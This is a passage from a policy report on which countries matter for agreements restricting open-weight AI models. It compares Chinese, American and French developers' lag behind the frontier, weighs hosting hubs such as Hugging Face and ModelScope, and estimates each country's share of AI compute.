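| Mistral Large 4 | France | 59.1 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | United States | 56.6 | 5.1 | 28.1 |
| *Claude Fable 5.2 (closed)* | United States | 75.2 | 65.2 | 78.7 |
| *Claude Opus 4.8 (closed, older)* | United States | 60.1 | 20.8 | 40.8 |

Ergo's first place among open models on the private test is somewhat suspect because Amazon wrote the test and knows the kind of work in it. The ranking of the other open models is more credible. The United States now has at least two open models in the same range as China's second-best, which it did not have in the spring.

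Chinese open models arrive two to three months after the closed frontier, and American ones about six months after it. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing and the Americans continued as they do now, new capabilities would become openly available roughly three months later. This assumes that American developers don't need the Chinese models. Some do use them, as Thinking Machines did with Kimi K2.5, so the delay might be a little longer. That is still a modest gain from what would be a very difficult negotiation, and most of the benefit would come from including both countries.

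France is a hard case because it has only one capable firm. Mistral Large 4 scores close to Claude Opus 4.8 on two of the three tests and well above it on the third, so Mistral is roughly a generation behind the closed frontier. If China and the United States both withheld their advanced open models, Mistral would probably have the best remaining one, or close to it. France is therefore like country C in the example, which adds nothing until the others have joined and then adds a great deal.

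Nearly all of France's capacity belongs to one firm, Mistral, so a promise that binds Mistral covers most of what the country can offer. This makes France easier to deal with than China, but it also makes France's place on a priority list less secure. Mistral could run short of money, sell itself to a foreign company or decide to keep its best models closed, and any of these would remove France from the ranking without a change in French policy. A negotiator who values France for its capacity should recheck that capacity every few months.

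### What companies keep closed

The six-month American lag reflects what American companies choose to publish, since they could release frontier models. If Anthropic, OpenAI or Google released the weights of its best model, the lag would fall to zero that day, and that model's capabilities would be openly available even if every other country held back.

OpenAI and Google show no sign of openly releasing their best models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, two days before launching GPT-5. The larger of the two gpt-oss models scored 140.8 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 scored 150.0. That 9.2-point gap is slightly larger than the average gap of eight points between the best open and closed models in early 2026. OpenAI in effect chose to release an open model several months behind its best closed one. Google likewise publishes its small Gemma models and keeps Gemini closed.

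Some American companies have moved quickly from closed to open models. Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing its weights, but by December Amazon's comparison included an open version. Amazon's earlier Nova models were also closed. *Amazon Unveils Ergo, Its First Open-Weights AI Model for Coding Agents* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the team that built Ergo was eleven months old when it published the weights. Neither company was the leader in closed models, which is probably part of the reason. A company that is behind gives up less revenue by publishing its weights and may win users from the leader.

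The small chance of a full frontier release should still carry some weight. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a leading American laboratory publishes its best model within the year. If an agreement with China alone is worth three months without such a release and nothing with one, its expected value is 2.7 months, only slightly less than three. The main benefit of including the United States is therefore a guarantee against such a release, which a ranking based only on published models would leave out.

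China also has closed models, but they matter less. Alibaba releases the weights of many Qwen models but withholds those of some of the strongest, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch's index in spring 2026. Three weeks after it launched, Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. If Alibaba had released the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus at launch, it would have been the best open model for at most three weeks.

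### The countries behind the leaders

Several other countries have trained models from scratch and published them, usually with public money:

- Switzerland. A consortium of universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) notes that it published the weights, data and training code, which makes Apertus fully open.
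- South Korea. The government has run a contest since 2025 to produce a national model. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, because Naver had used a component of Alibaba's Qwen for processing images. Teams led by LG, SK Telecom and Upstage went through.
- India. Sarvam AI, a start-up, presented a model with 105 billion parameters in February 2026.
- Japan. The National Institute of Informatics released a model with 172 billion parameters at the end of 2024.

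None of these is in Lambert's timeline. Switzerland's Apertus is the most instructive, because its developers didn't lack computing power. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than Epoch's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. Apertus doesn't compete with Kimi at coding or long tasks, and was never meant to, because its developers focused on openness, lawful data and coverage of more than a thousand languages. The know-how for turning a given amount of compute into a strong model is scarce, and judging countries by their large training runs would overrate Switzerland.

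The United Arab Emirates is a hard case because it has money and chips but few original models. Its Technology Innovation Institute published Falcon-40B in May 2023. Epoch scores Falcon-40B at 103.5, about level with a small model that Meta released two months later and far below the first GPT-4 (126.0). In September 2025, a university in Abu Dhabi and the technology company G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Qwen weights. The university has since trained its own 70-billion-parameter base model, so the Emirates can build models without Qwen, though less capable ones.

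Judging by its current releases, including the United Arab Emirates would add nothing to a limit on frontier models, but it is unclear how long that will last. Amazon's eleven-month effort suggests that a rich organisation can go from no open frontier model to a very good one within a year, but Amazon already had its own chips, an earlier family of models and easy access to American researchers. A country with only money and data centres would probably need longer. It is sensible to leave such a country off the first list and watch for signs of change, above all the hiring of an experienced team and the start of a very large training run.

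### Singapore and the borrowed model

AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, develops the country's national model, SEA-LION, for the languages of Southeast Asia. The first versions, in 2023, were small models trained from scratch. Later ones used Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma as a base. In November 2025 AI Singapore released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B.

By the definition above, Singapore has little capacity. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, AI Singapore would have to find another base for the next version of SEA-LION, as it has done before. This one-way dependence weakens the case for treating every country with a "national model" as a developer country. Governments use the phrase for anything from a model trained on their own supercomputer to a downloaded Chinese model given a few weeks of extra training.

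One argument against dismissing such countries altogether is that further training can greatly improve an existing open model. K3.1 Pro is K3 with further training, and it scored 77.9 on DeepSWE in Amazon's tests, compared with 67.5 for K3 in Moonshot's. The different testers may explain part of the improvement, but hardly all of it. K3's weights were public from July, so in principle any sufficiently skilled team could have made a similar improvement and published the result. Teams will still be able to do this even if Moonshot never publishes another model.

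A country could therefore advance the open frontier for a while without training anything from scratch. It would need researchers who know how to do large-scale further training, and enough chips to do it on a model of nearly three trillion parameters. AI Singapore works with models about a hundredth of that size and aims to improve their Malay and Thai, so this doesn't raise Singapore's score. But negotiators should ask what a country's developers add to foreign models before ruling the country out. The ability to train from scratch is still the better test over several years, because developers eventually run out of ways to improve an ageing base model.

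### Whether distillation makes China dependent

The American accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude raises the same problem for China, which tops the list. If Chinese developers need the outputs of American closed models to keep up, part of China's apparent capacity should be attributed to the United States.

K3 came close to the frontier on public coding tests, but British and American government testers found it well below the latest closed models at hacking (UK AISI and CAISI, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder takes this as support for the distillation charge. Distillation could plausibly explain the gap, because closed services refuse or divert many requests about hacking, and a model trained on their answers would learn less about it.

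The inference is weak, though, because a developer that had put more effort into coding than into hacking would get the same results. Uneven performance is also not unique to Chinese models. Ergo, which is not part of this dispute, beats the closed Claude Opus 5.5 by three points on DeepSWE but solves 20.5% of Amazon's longest private tasks, against 60.1% for Opus. And by the end of the year, K3.1 Pro had caught up with a closed model from June on AISI's simulated networks. When K3 came out, Lambert credited Moonshot in Interconnects with doing the known things well, from data and algorithms to training environments, with far fewer resources than its American rivals. China has received about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, against 72% for the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Distillation would be an attractive way to make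 up for that gap, which is a reason to suspect it but does not prove that it happened.

China's importance to an agreement depends on how much longer its lag would be without access to American models. Nobody has published a good estimate. If the lag would grow by two months, Chinese open models would arrive four or five months after the frontier instead of two or three, while American ones would still arrive after six. China's restraint alone would then delay open models by one or two months instead of three, and the United States could get a similar delay without China's agreement by policing access to its own companies' services. If the lag would grow by only two weeks, China is about as important as its releases suggest.

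The dependence is also likely to shrink. The provider of a closed model can block an account it suspects of collecting training data, but anyone with enough hardware can run K3.1 Pro and train on as many of its answers as they like. If American services were cut off today, Chinese developers and everyone else could still train on K3.1 Pro, which matched the best closed models of September 2026.

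## Hosting the weights

Moonshot trained Kimi K3 in China but put the weights on the servers of Hugging Face, a company based in Brooklyn. The United States therefore has some authority over a model that no American developer made. In principle, a country could be a priority for what it hosts even if its own developers published nothing. How much this matters depends on what "hosting" means, because people use the word for four different activities, and a different state may have authority over each.

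### Storing, mirroring, running and renting out space

Model hubs store weights for download. The state where a hub has its legal seat can order it to delete a file from all its servers, including those abroad. The state where its staff work can fine or prosecute those who refuse to comply. The state where the servers are located can seize the disks, but this achieves little if the hub can distribute the same file from another country within hours.

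A mirror is a copy stored elsewhere. Some mirrors are only temporary caches. In 2024 Hugging Face delivered files through Amazon's CloudFront network, which has more than 400 locations worldwide. A hub that deletes a file can have such caches cleared too. An independent mirror has its own operator, and an order to the original hub doesn't bind that operator. Many of these mirrors are private. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories*, for example, explains how a company can combine downloads from Hugging Face with its own local store of models.

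An inference provider can see its customers' requests and usually knows who is paying, so a government can still demand screening or reports from it long after the weights are public. The provider's home state and the state where its servers are located both have strong leverage over it, and a state where it has customers can threaten to bar it from the market.

The owner of a data centre may do none of these things and only rent out space, power or machines. The state where the data centre stands has the clearest authority here, because the building can't be moved. But the owner often doesn't know which weights are on a tenant's disks, so authority over the building is mostly a way to control computing power and gives little control over who can get the weights.

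### Hugging Face, ModelScope and GitHub

Nearly all of Hugging Face's legal ties are to the United States. Its *Terms of Service* (2022) identify the company as a Delaware corporation, send disputes to New York City courts under New York law, and require users to comply with American export controls and sanctions. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* (2026), from a site that tracks such documents, shows that New York law still applied after a May 2026 update. Hugging Face's *Storage Regions on the Hub* states that repositories are stored in the United States unless a paying organisation chooses the European Union. Its *Hub documentation* lists Asia-Pacific and Saudi regions as coming soon. The company also has an office in Paris, which gives France some power over its staff but much less over the company.

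Hugging Face lets developers "gate" a model, so that users must request access before downloading it. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the developer accepts or rejects each user and can see who has access. Hugging Face can remove anything at its sole discretion, though under its 2022 terms it won't delete copies other users have made. It also publishes the takedown notices it receives.

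ModelScope is based in Hangzhou and is under Chinese authority. Alibaba and the China Computer Federation, a professional society, started it, according to China Services Info's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026). It grew from 70,000 to 170,000 models and from 16 million to 25 million users in the nine months to March 2026, according to Alibaba Cloud figures in GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). People can download most of its models without an account, according to ModelScope's page on Hugging Face, which was written when the site had only about 700 models. Where that is still true, ModelScope has no names to record for those downloads.

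GitHub, the code-sharing site that Microsoft owns, is a harder case because it denies being a model hub. In letters to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, it argued that its file-size limits make it ill-suited to distributing models (eSafety, *Log 200 Document Set*, 2026). GitHub blocks files larger than 100 MiB, and its separate service for large files has a limit of between 2 and 5 GiB.

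eSafety disagreed. Australian law covers any service that has making models available as one of its purposes and lets users upload them, and the regulator pointed out that a user can upload a model as several files. Splitting a model is in fact normal. Hugging Face stored the 131 GB of Meta's Llama 3 70B in 30 pieces. K3 would need about 290 pieces at GitHub's 5 GiB limit, which is a nuisance but not a barrier. A government that writes rules for hubs must also decide whether to include sites that only link to files, as GitHub often does.

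### What the home state could require

Australia already requires hubs to have and enforce policies against the worst material, such as child sexual abuse imagery, respond to reports and try to deter misuse. The regulator, eSafety, dropped several other proposed duties, including an assessment of safer design features, after hearing that some were disproportionate and infeasible, according to its *Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024). A home state worried about highly capable models could ask hubs for other measures, but their effect would depend largely on whether copies of the models had already spread.

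| Measure | Before copies spread | After copies spread |
|---|---|---|
| Test results before listing | Keeps an untested model off the site and gives testers time | Does nothing about the original, but can apply to derived models |
| Provenance labels | Show which model a new one comes from | Help find the derived models of a dangerous parent |
| Download records | May deter a few users | Show who took a copy from this hub |
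| Removal | Can prevent most copying if it comes early enough | Makes the model harder to find |
| Incident reports | Can lead a hub to delay a related release | Warn other hubs, inference providers and likely victims |

Requiring test results has the most potential, because it applies before anyone has a copy, but the number of models makes it difficult. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) counted more than 2.1 million model repositories on Hugging Face, with thousands added daily, and calls manual review at that scale impractical. A capability threshold would solve most of this problem, since few developers release models as capable as K3. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which grew out of a 2024 workshop with GitHub, raises two other objections. Review before upload fits badly with models that developers build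 in public and revise often, and it could turn a neutral host into a publisher. A threshold would help only with the first.

Many open-weight models lack the information that provenance labels would need. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training data and 32% specified a licence. A hub could supplement what uploaders declare by using software to compare weight files. Light fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the software can often identify a model's parent. This would help the hub find affected models if testers discovered a serious problem in one that already had hundreds of descendants.

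Download records are useful only if users identify themselves, which makes the models less open. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check their users' identities and would destroy the core of open access, while doing little about domestic misuse. Even a perfect record would not cover people who get the file from someone who downloaded it. Partnership on AI similarly argues that penalties work better against registered uploaders than against people who download.

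The larger a model's file, the more time a hub has to remove it before someone finishes downloading a copy. K3's 1.56 terabytes take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, but only about 21 minutes over the ten-gigabit connection of a well-equipped data centre, so a hub would have to act within minutes to be sure of stopping every copy. Later removal often leaves duplicates behind. Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an image model that people had used to make child abuse imagery, and eSafety told GitHub that even if the original was gone from its site, the same or substantially the same model was still available there.

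Incident reports require few resources and remain useful after release, but they need a confidential channel. According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, reporting a repository opens a public discussion. This suits a licence complaint but is poorly suited to reporting a dangerous capability, such as a model's ability to hack into power stations.

### Do most downloads pass through a few obedient sites?

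The argument for prioritizing the country where a model-hosting hub is based has three premises: most downloads pass through a few sites, those sites obey local law, and users will not switch to others.

The evidence that hosting is concentrated is good but indirect. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* found that Hugging Face had about 89% of the repositories on the five hubs it covered. OpenCSG, a Chinese hub, had 192,556 and ModelScope had 68,736, though ModelScope's count has since more than doubled. All five hubs are American or Chinese, so two governments have authority over nearly everything on them. However, repository counts don't measure downloads, and a hub with fewer models can still have many users. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* also reports that China has blocked Hugging Face, which gives Chinese developers a strong reason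 to use domestic sites.

Concentration also depends on the type of model. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hubs for image models that their makers advertised for uses the hubs prohibit or restrict, mostly sexual content and copyright infringement. They found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. Two specialist sites, Civitai and CivArchive, hosted 79% of them, while Hugging Face hosted 621 and ModelScope 20. An agreement about this kind of model would need to cover a different list of hubs, and perhaps of countries.

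Whether hubs obey the law depends partly on how closely anyone checks. After eSafety warned that Australians were using models from Hugging Face to make child abuse imagery, the company changed its terms for all account holders, who must now take steps to minimise such misuse of what they upload. eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million if Hugging Face fails to enforce the new terms. This supports the premise that large hubs obey the law, but it weakens the case for prioritising their home states, because Australia obtained a worldwide change even though Hugging Face is not based there. However, a change of terms is easier to obtain than the removal of a popular model. In the same campaign, a British provider of "nudify" services withdrew them from Australia and apparently nowhere else.

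Written policies are also weak evidence of practice. In a July letter from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, Senator Maggie Hassan cited tests by the watchdog AI Forensics of tools that Hugging Face runs in the browser. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing tools readily undressed a clothed woman in a photograph, although the company's policy forbids sexual content without consent. Of nearly 500 tools, 3% showed signs of moderating outputs and none moderated inputs. Hugging Face had reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was technically impossible. If a hub doesn't enforce its rules on tools it runs itself, a government would have to check whether it follows rules on stored files, and the hub's home state is better placed to do that than Australia.

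The weakest premise is that users will not move to another platform. Wang and colleagues found that 40.76% of the harmful image models they studied were mirrored across hubs, and that about 12% were still accessible after the original platform banned them. Civitai tightened its policy on 23 April 2025, and the next day a large number of these models appeared on CivArchive. CivArchive publishes no content policy and mostly supplies descriptions and links to files on other sites, so a rule that covered only stored files might not apply to it at all.

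Bans on image models are easier to evade because many of these models are small add-ons to a larger model, and their makers expect bans. But developers of language models already use several hubs for ordinary commercial reasons. *支持的模型和数据集*, part of the documentation for the popular training tool ms-swift, lists ModelScope and Hugging Face addresses for the same models. Mistral's models are on ModelScope too. Alibaba Cloud's *Model Gallery* offers models from both hubs for deployment without any setup. A user who can't find a model on Hugging Face may only need to change one line of code to download it from another hub.

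Peer-to-peer copying doesn't need a hub. With BitTorrent, each person who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to others, and the software checks every piece against a digital fingerprint. In March 2023, about a week after Meta announced its first Llama model, the weights appeared on BitTorrent, though Meta had offered them only to approved researchers. That September, Mistral published its first model by posting a BitTorrent link.

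Some users stay with hubs because they trust them. Some models come with code that runs when a user loads them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* found such code in 1.7% of Hugging Face's repositories and 4.7% of ModelScope's. An attacker can upload an altered version that takes over the user's computer, so cautious companies have a reason to avoid unknown mirrors. But a skilled attacker who wants the weights can avoid this risk by checking their fingerprint and writing new code to load them.

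### Why the second hub matters

An invented example shows how this affects a ranking. Suppose American hubs handle 80% of downloads of a dangerous model, Chinese hubs 15%, and all other sources 5%. If only one of the two countries removes the model, 30% of its hubs' users give up and the rest download it from the other country's hubs. If both remove it, copies remain only on torrents and obscure sites, and 70% give up.

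The United States alone then prevents 24% of downloads, China alone prevents 4.5%, and the two together prevent 66.5%. China's hubs handle less than a fifth as many downloads as the American ones, but China adds 42.5 percentage points when it joins second, mainly because users blocked from American hubs would otherwise go to ModelScope. On average over the two joining orders, the United States contributes 43 points and China 23.5.

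Each user counts equally in these percentages, and those who give up are mostly casual users. Removal would hinder the opportunistic attackers in Commey's model much more than it would hinder a state agency, which can download every model of interest on the day it is released.

### Making hosts liable for Chinese models

The debate in the United States has focused more on Chinese models than on dangerous ones. According to *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026), by September 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly considering an executive order that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also reportedly considering adding Moonshot to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to a foreign firm. The listing alone probably wouldn't stop Hugging Face from hosting Moonshot's K3, because distributing published weights to other people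 is not the same as supplying Moonshot. A liability order, however, would apply to hosts directly.

The order's effect would depend on what counts as a Chinese model. If the order covered only files that Chinese companies upload, a third party could rename K3 and upload it again. If it covered derived models, Hugging Face would have to trace the origins of millions of repositories, most of which disclose little about how their models were made. A cautious host would probably remove anything doubtful, including models that American companies built from Chinese ones.

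The order could also weaken American authority over later releases. Users who wanted Qwen or Kimi would get used to downloading them from ModelScope or a third country, where the US government can't demand test results or removal. Making hosts liable for a model's origin would therefore reduce the concentration of hosting that makes the United States important. Fewer users would leave if hosts were instead liable for listing models that had failed a test, regardless of who made them.

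*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) rejects a general ban on open models but proposes banning those that fail a safety assessment. People would need a platform like Hugging Face to get the weights, or would have to run the model on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would not stop every determined user, but it would push the model into the same underground market as stolen credit cards. MacCarthy identifies offshore facilities as the main gap and proposes cooperating with China to close it.

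This argument is persuasive for very large models and ordinary companies, but less so for small models, which need no cloud provider. It also understates how easily anyone can use ModelScope today. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. For a model as large as K3, the companies that run it are a better chokepoint than the sites that store it.

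A ban may also be unlawful. Sharma doubts that the government could lawfully forbid downloads and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted, such as an order to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems, works through the government's own purchasing. One reason for doubt is that the Constitution protects speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. Other governments can rely less on an American promise to remove models if an American court may strike down the law behind it.

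Opponents of a ban also make an economic argument. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argues under the heading "Regulate conduct, not code" that barring Chinese open models could weaken American competition because start-ups and researchers use them regularly. This is a strong objection to a rule based on nationality, but a weaker one to a rule that would remove only the few models that fail a test.

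China may restrict its open-weight models even without an agreement. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reports that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. To be effective, such a rule would have to cover ModelScope, since foreigners can download from it. If China restricted its best weights for its own reasons, a promise to do so would add little to an agreement, but a promise to remove dangerous foreign models from ModelScope would still be useful.

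### Which aims need the hosting countries

Hosting matters most as a criterion for rules on hubs and inference providers. The United States is the first country to approach and China the second, and much of the value comes from including both. A small country with no large hub can wait, but negotiators should watch where blocked models reappear, because a new hub needs little more than storage, bandwidth and a government that allows it.

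Authority over hosting is a useful supplement to authority over developers for common testing before release. If the main hubs refused to list a highly capable model without test results, even a developer in a non-participating country would have a reason to get it tested, because it would lose some users by publishing elsewhere. This incentive is weak for an already famous developer like Moonshot, since people would have looked for K3 wherever it was published.

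For joint management of compute, the countries that matter are those that supply the chips or house the data centres, and whether a country stores weights is almost irrelevant.

Almost any partner can provide a reliable place to keep a shared public model's weights. K3, for example, would fit on one ordinary hard drive. The partners should still keep copies in more than one jurisdiction, because Hugging Face's users must comply with American sanctions, and a change in them could cut off a partner.

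## Supplying and hosting computing power

Almost any country can store Kimi K3's weights, but running the model takes at least half a dozen expensive chips, and training it takes thousands. Few countries make such chips or have many of them, so compute looks easier to control than weights. A country can have power over compute in three ways: it can make chips or the machines and materials chipmakers need, host the data centres where developers train models, or host the computers that run models after publication.

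### Who makes the chips

American companies, above all Nvidia, design most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks three critical parts: logic wafers, which do the calculating; packaging, which joins the pieces together; and high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. TSMC makes the wafers and does the packaging, while South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the memory. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply chemicals, silicon and other machines.

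A chip that lacks any of these parts is useless, so one determined supplier can often stop a sale without help from the others. In the terms used earlier, a supply restriction is closer to a best-shot good than to a weakest link. The United States already acts as the determined supplier. Under its "foreign direct product" rule, it claims authority over advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology, wherever the chips are going. Dutch or Korean participation therefore adds less to a restriction than ASML's or SK Hynix's importance suggests. It does help with enforcement, since those governments can inspect their own exporters, and it gives some assurance that buyers won't find a replacement for the American technology.

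The suppliers also differ in how quickly a refusal to sell takes effect. A developer that can't buy finished chips is affected within months. A factory that can't buy a new lithography machine keeps using its old ones, so the effect on chip output appears years later.

China has some leverage of its own. American chipmakers buy more than 5% of their equipment and materials from China, which also has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). A restriction aimed at China could therefore hurt the countries that impose it.

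Companies often work outside the country where they have their headquarters. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) links Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of the recorded activities takes place in Switzerland. It links Vietnamese companies to one position, while four activities take place in Vietnam, including chip assembly and testing. Liu and Turobov add that neither a company's nationality nor the location of its activities gives a government control by itself. The same applies to an American cloud company's data centre in Malaysia.

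### Where the chips are

The American share of 72% and the Chinese share of about 10% since 2022 come from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* and include Chinese-made chips. Epoch derived them largely from customs records, which it could do because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The American lead is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that the United States received 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. China's share is larger when measured by the number of chips, because many of its chips are weak.

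*China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes a very different estimate from Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who puts China at 21% of global computing capacity and the United States at 46%. Wu's measure appears to include ordinary computing as well as AI chips, which would explain much of the difference. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an older estimate from Epoch that covers only large clusters of AI chips.

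| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute received since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute received, first half of 2026 | 78% | Not given | 何 |
| Number of AI chips | Not given | About 18% | 何 |
| Performance of large AI clusters, 2025 | About 75% | About 15% | Gomes |
| All computing capacity | 46% | 21% | Li |

On the first measure, all other countries together have about 18%. Epoch notes that Germany, Japan and France, which used to lead in scientific supercomputing, now play marginal roles in AI clusters.

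Figures on the location and ownership of AI chips do not show who uses them, which is their biggest omission for choosing negotiating partners. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. But most frontier developers do not own the chips they use. If a Chinese company rents a data centre in Malaysia, the chips count towards Malaysia's share by location and the owner's country's share by ownership, but not towards China's share in either case.

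Secrecy and smuggling make the Chinese numbers even less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese clusters as a lower bound because much of China's infrastructure is hidden. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power at that time.

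*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large data centres, running or under construction in July 2026, represent capacity equal to about 27% of deployed AI compute. Three of the top 60 are in China. An inspection system that covered only these sites would miss most of the world's AI chips, though it might detect most of the largest training runs.

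None of the estimates separates chips used for training from chips that run finished models. A survey of public cloud services that Gomes cites comes closest, separating a "Compute North" with chips suited to training from a "Compute South" with chips suited only to running models. It found public cloud services in 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. China and the United States had 49 of the 101 cloud regions with AI chips. Because the survey counts regions rather than chips, it helps identify which countries could take on a role, but not how much they could do.

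### Before and after release

Computing power gives a government the most influence over a model before it has been trained. To train it, a developer needs thousands of chips in one place, or in a few closely connected places, for weeks. The chipmaker knows who bought the chips, and the data centre's owner can see who is paying and how much power the job draws. Either can refuse the customer, and a government can require test results before training continues or the developer publishes the model.

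After a model is published, influence depends on its size. K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes. An accelerator (a specialised AI chip) such as Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so the weights need at least six. Six accelerators leave 168 gigabytes of working memory, which the model needs to keep track of each conversation, and a standard server with eight leaves 744. Moonshot recommends at least 64 H20 chips, although 17 of the 96-gigabyte version would hold the weights. The additional chips make the model fast enough to be useful to many people at once.

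Stored at 4 bits per parameter, a small model with nine billion parameters takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, which fits in an ordinary laptop's memory. At 16 bits per parameter, it would take up 18 gigabytes. K3 can't be shrunk in the same way, because its file already uses only about 4.5 bits per parameter.

A user without enough memory to hold K3 could keep its weights on disk and load only those needed at each step, but this would be slow. K3 uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, which means loading about 58 gigabytes. With a fast consumer disk that reads 7 gigabytes a second, one token would take about eight seconds and a 1,000-token answer more than two hours. Keeping frequently used parameters in memory would help somewhat, but the model would still be too slow for a long hacking job.

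Control over compute keeps K3 from casual attackers, who have no suitable machine, but does little to stop a criminal group that can rent a single server under a false name, and nothing to stop a state with its own data centres. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) quotes a senior engineer at Z.ai who thinks that publishing the largest models changes little, because most people cannot deploy them at a scale that would threaten China's national security, and the United States, which can, already has better ones. This is a fair point about threats to a large state, but it is less reassuring for a hospital, because an attacker may need only one copy of the model to harm it.

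The influence of countries that host servers also fades over time. Gomes cites a finding that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. The cost fell partly because developers learned to get the same ability from smaller models. A capability that needs a server today may run on a laptop in a few years, and the host countries will then have no say over its use.

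Gomes proposes building checks into chips that would provide proof of what they are running and block large jobs that lack approval. This would give chipmaking countries some influence after a model is released. It would take years because existing chips have no such checks, and it would do little about models small enough to run on older hardware. Gomes also warns that restrictions alone push users from cloud services to private machines and smuggled chips, which nobody can audit. This is a good reason to pair any limit on compute with legal access to a supervised service.

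### China's shortage

In May 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5% as much compute as the United States and was two years behind as a result, according to Cheung and Wang. Epoch's shares imply that China had about 14% of the US level, and Wu's imply about 46%. Liang may have been counting only the best chips, and he had an obvious reason to stress the shortage to investors, who could pay for more. Still, his figure is much closer to Epoch's than to Wu's.

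Production figures also suggest that China has a severe shortage of computing power. Epoch expects Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Spending shows a similar gap: in 2025 the four biggest American technology firms put $350 billion or more into AI, against less than $40 billion for comparable Chinese firms.

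A country two years behind in compute can publish models two or three months behind the frontier because one training run uses a tiny part of the national stock. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the total at the end of 2025 was about 2 million. Running at 40% of its rated speed, that stock could repeat the whole training run of Kimi K2.5, which Epoch estimates at 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, in about two hours. One hundredth of it could do so in a little over eight days. K3 must have taken more, and developers also use a lot of compute on unpublished experiments. Still, the shortage probably limits how many experiments Chinese developers can run and customers they can serve more than it limits any single training run.

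A country's share of world compute is a poor measure of its ability to produce a dangerous open model. A country with 1% of China's chips could host a serious training run if those chips were all in one place.

Cheung and Wang argue that the shortage is also a reason Chinese companies release their models openly. They cannot match American hardware, so they let developers everywhere improve the models. Once the weights are public, Chinese chipmakers can adapt their chips to the model, which weakens Nvidia's hold on AI software. A company without enough chips to serve its users can let other companies serve them, as Moonshot did with K3 after putting its own subscribers on a waiting list. Some companies also think foreigners would not trust them if their models were closed. A product director at Z.ai told an interviewer that Americans "just don't accept your API", meaning a paid service on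 Chinese servers.

The companies that keep models closed give some support to the argument that a shortage of chips leads developers to publish theirs. ByteDance, which keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba, which withholds some of its best, both have large cloud businesses and so have more to gain from selling access. But Amazon has plenty of chips and still published Ergo. Being behind the leaders may explain openness better than a shortage of chips does, though the shortage may be one reason developers are behind.

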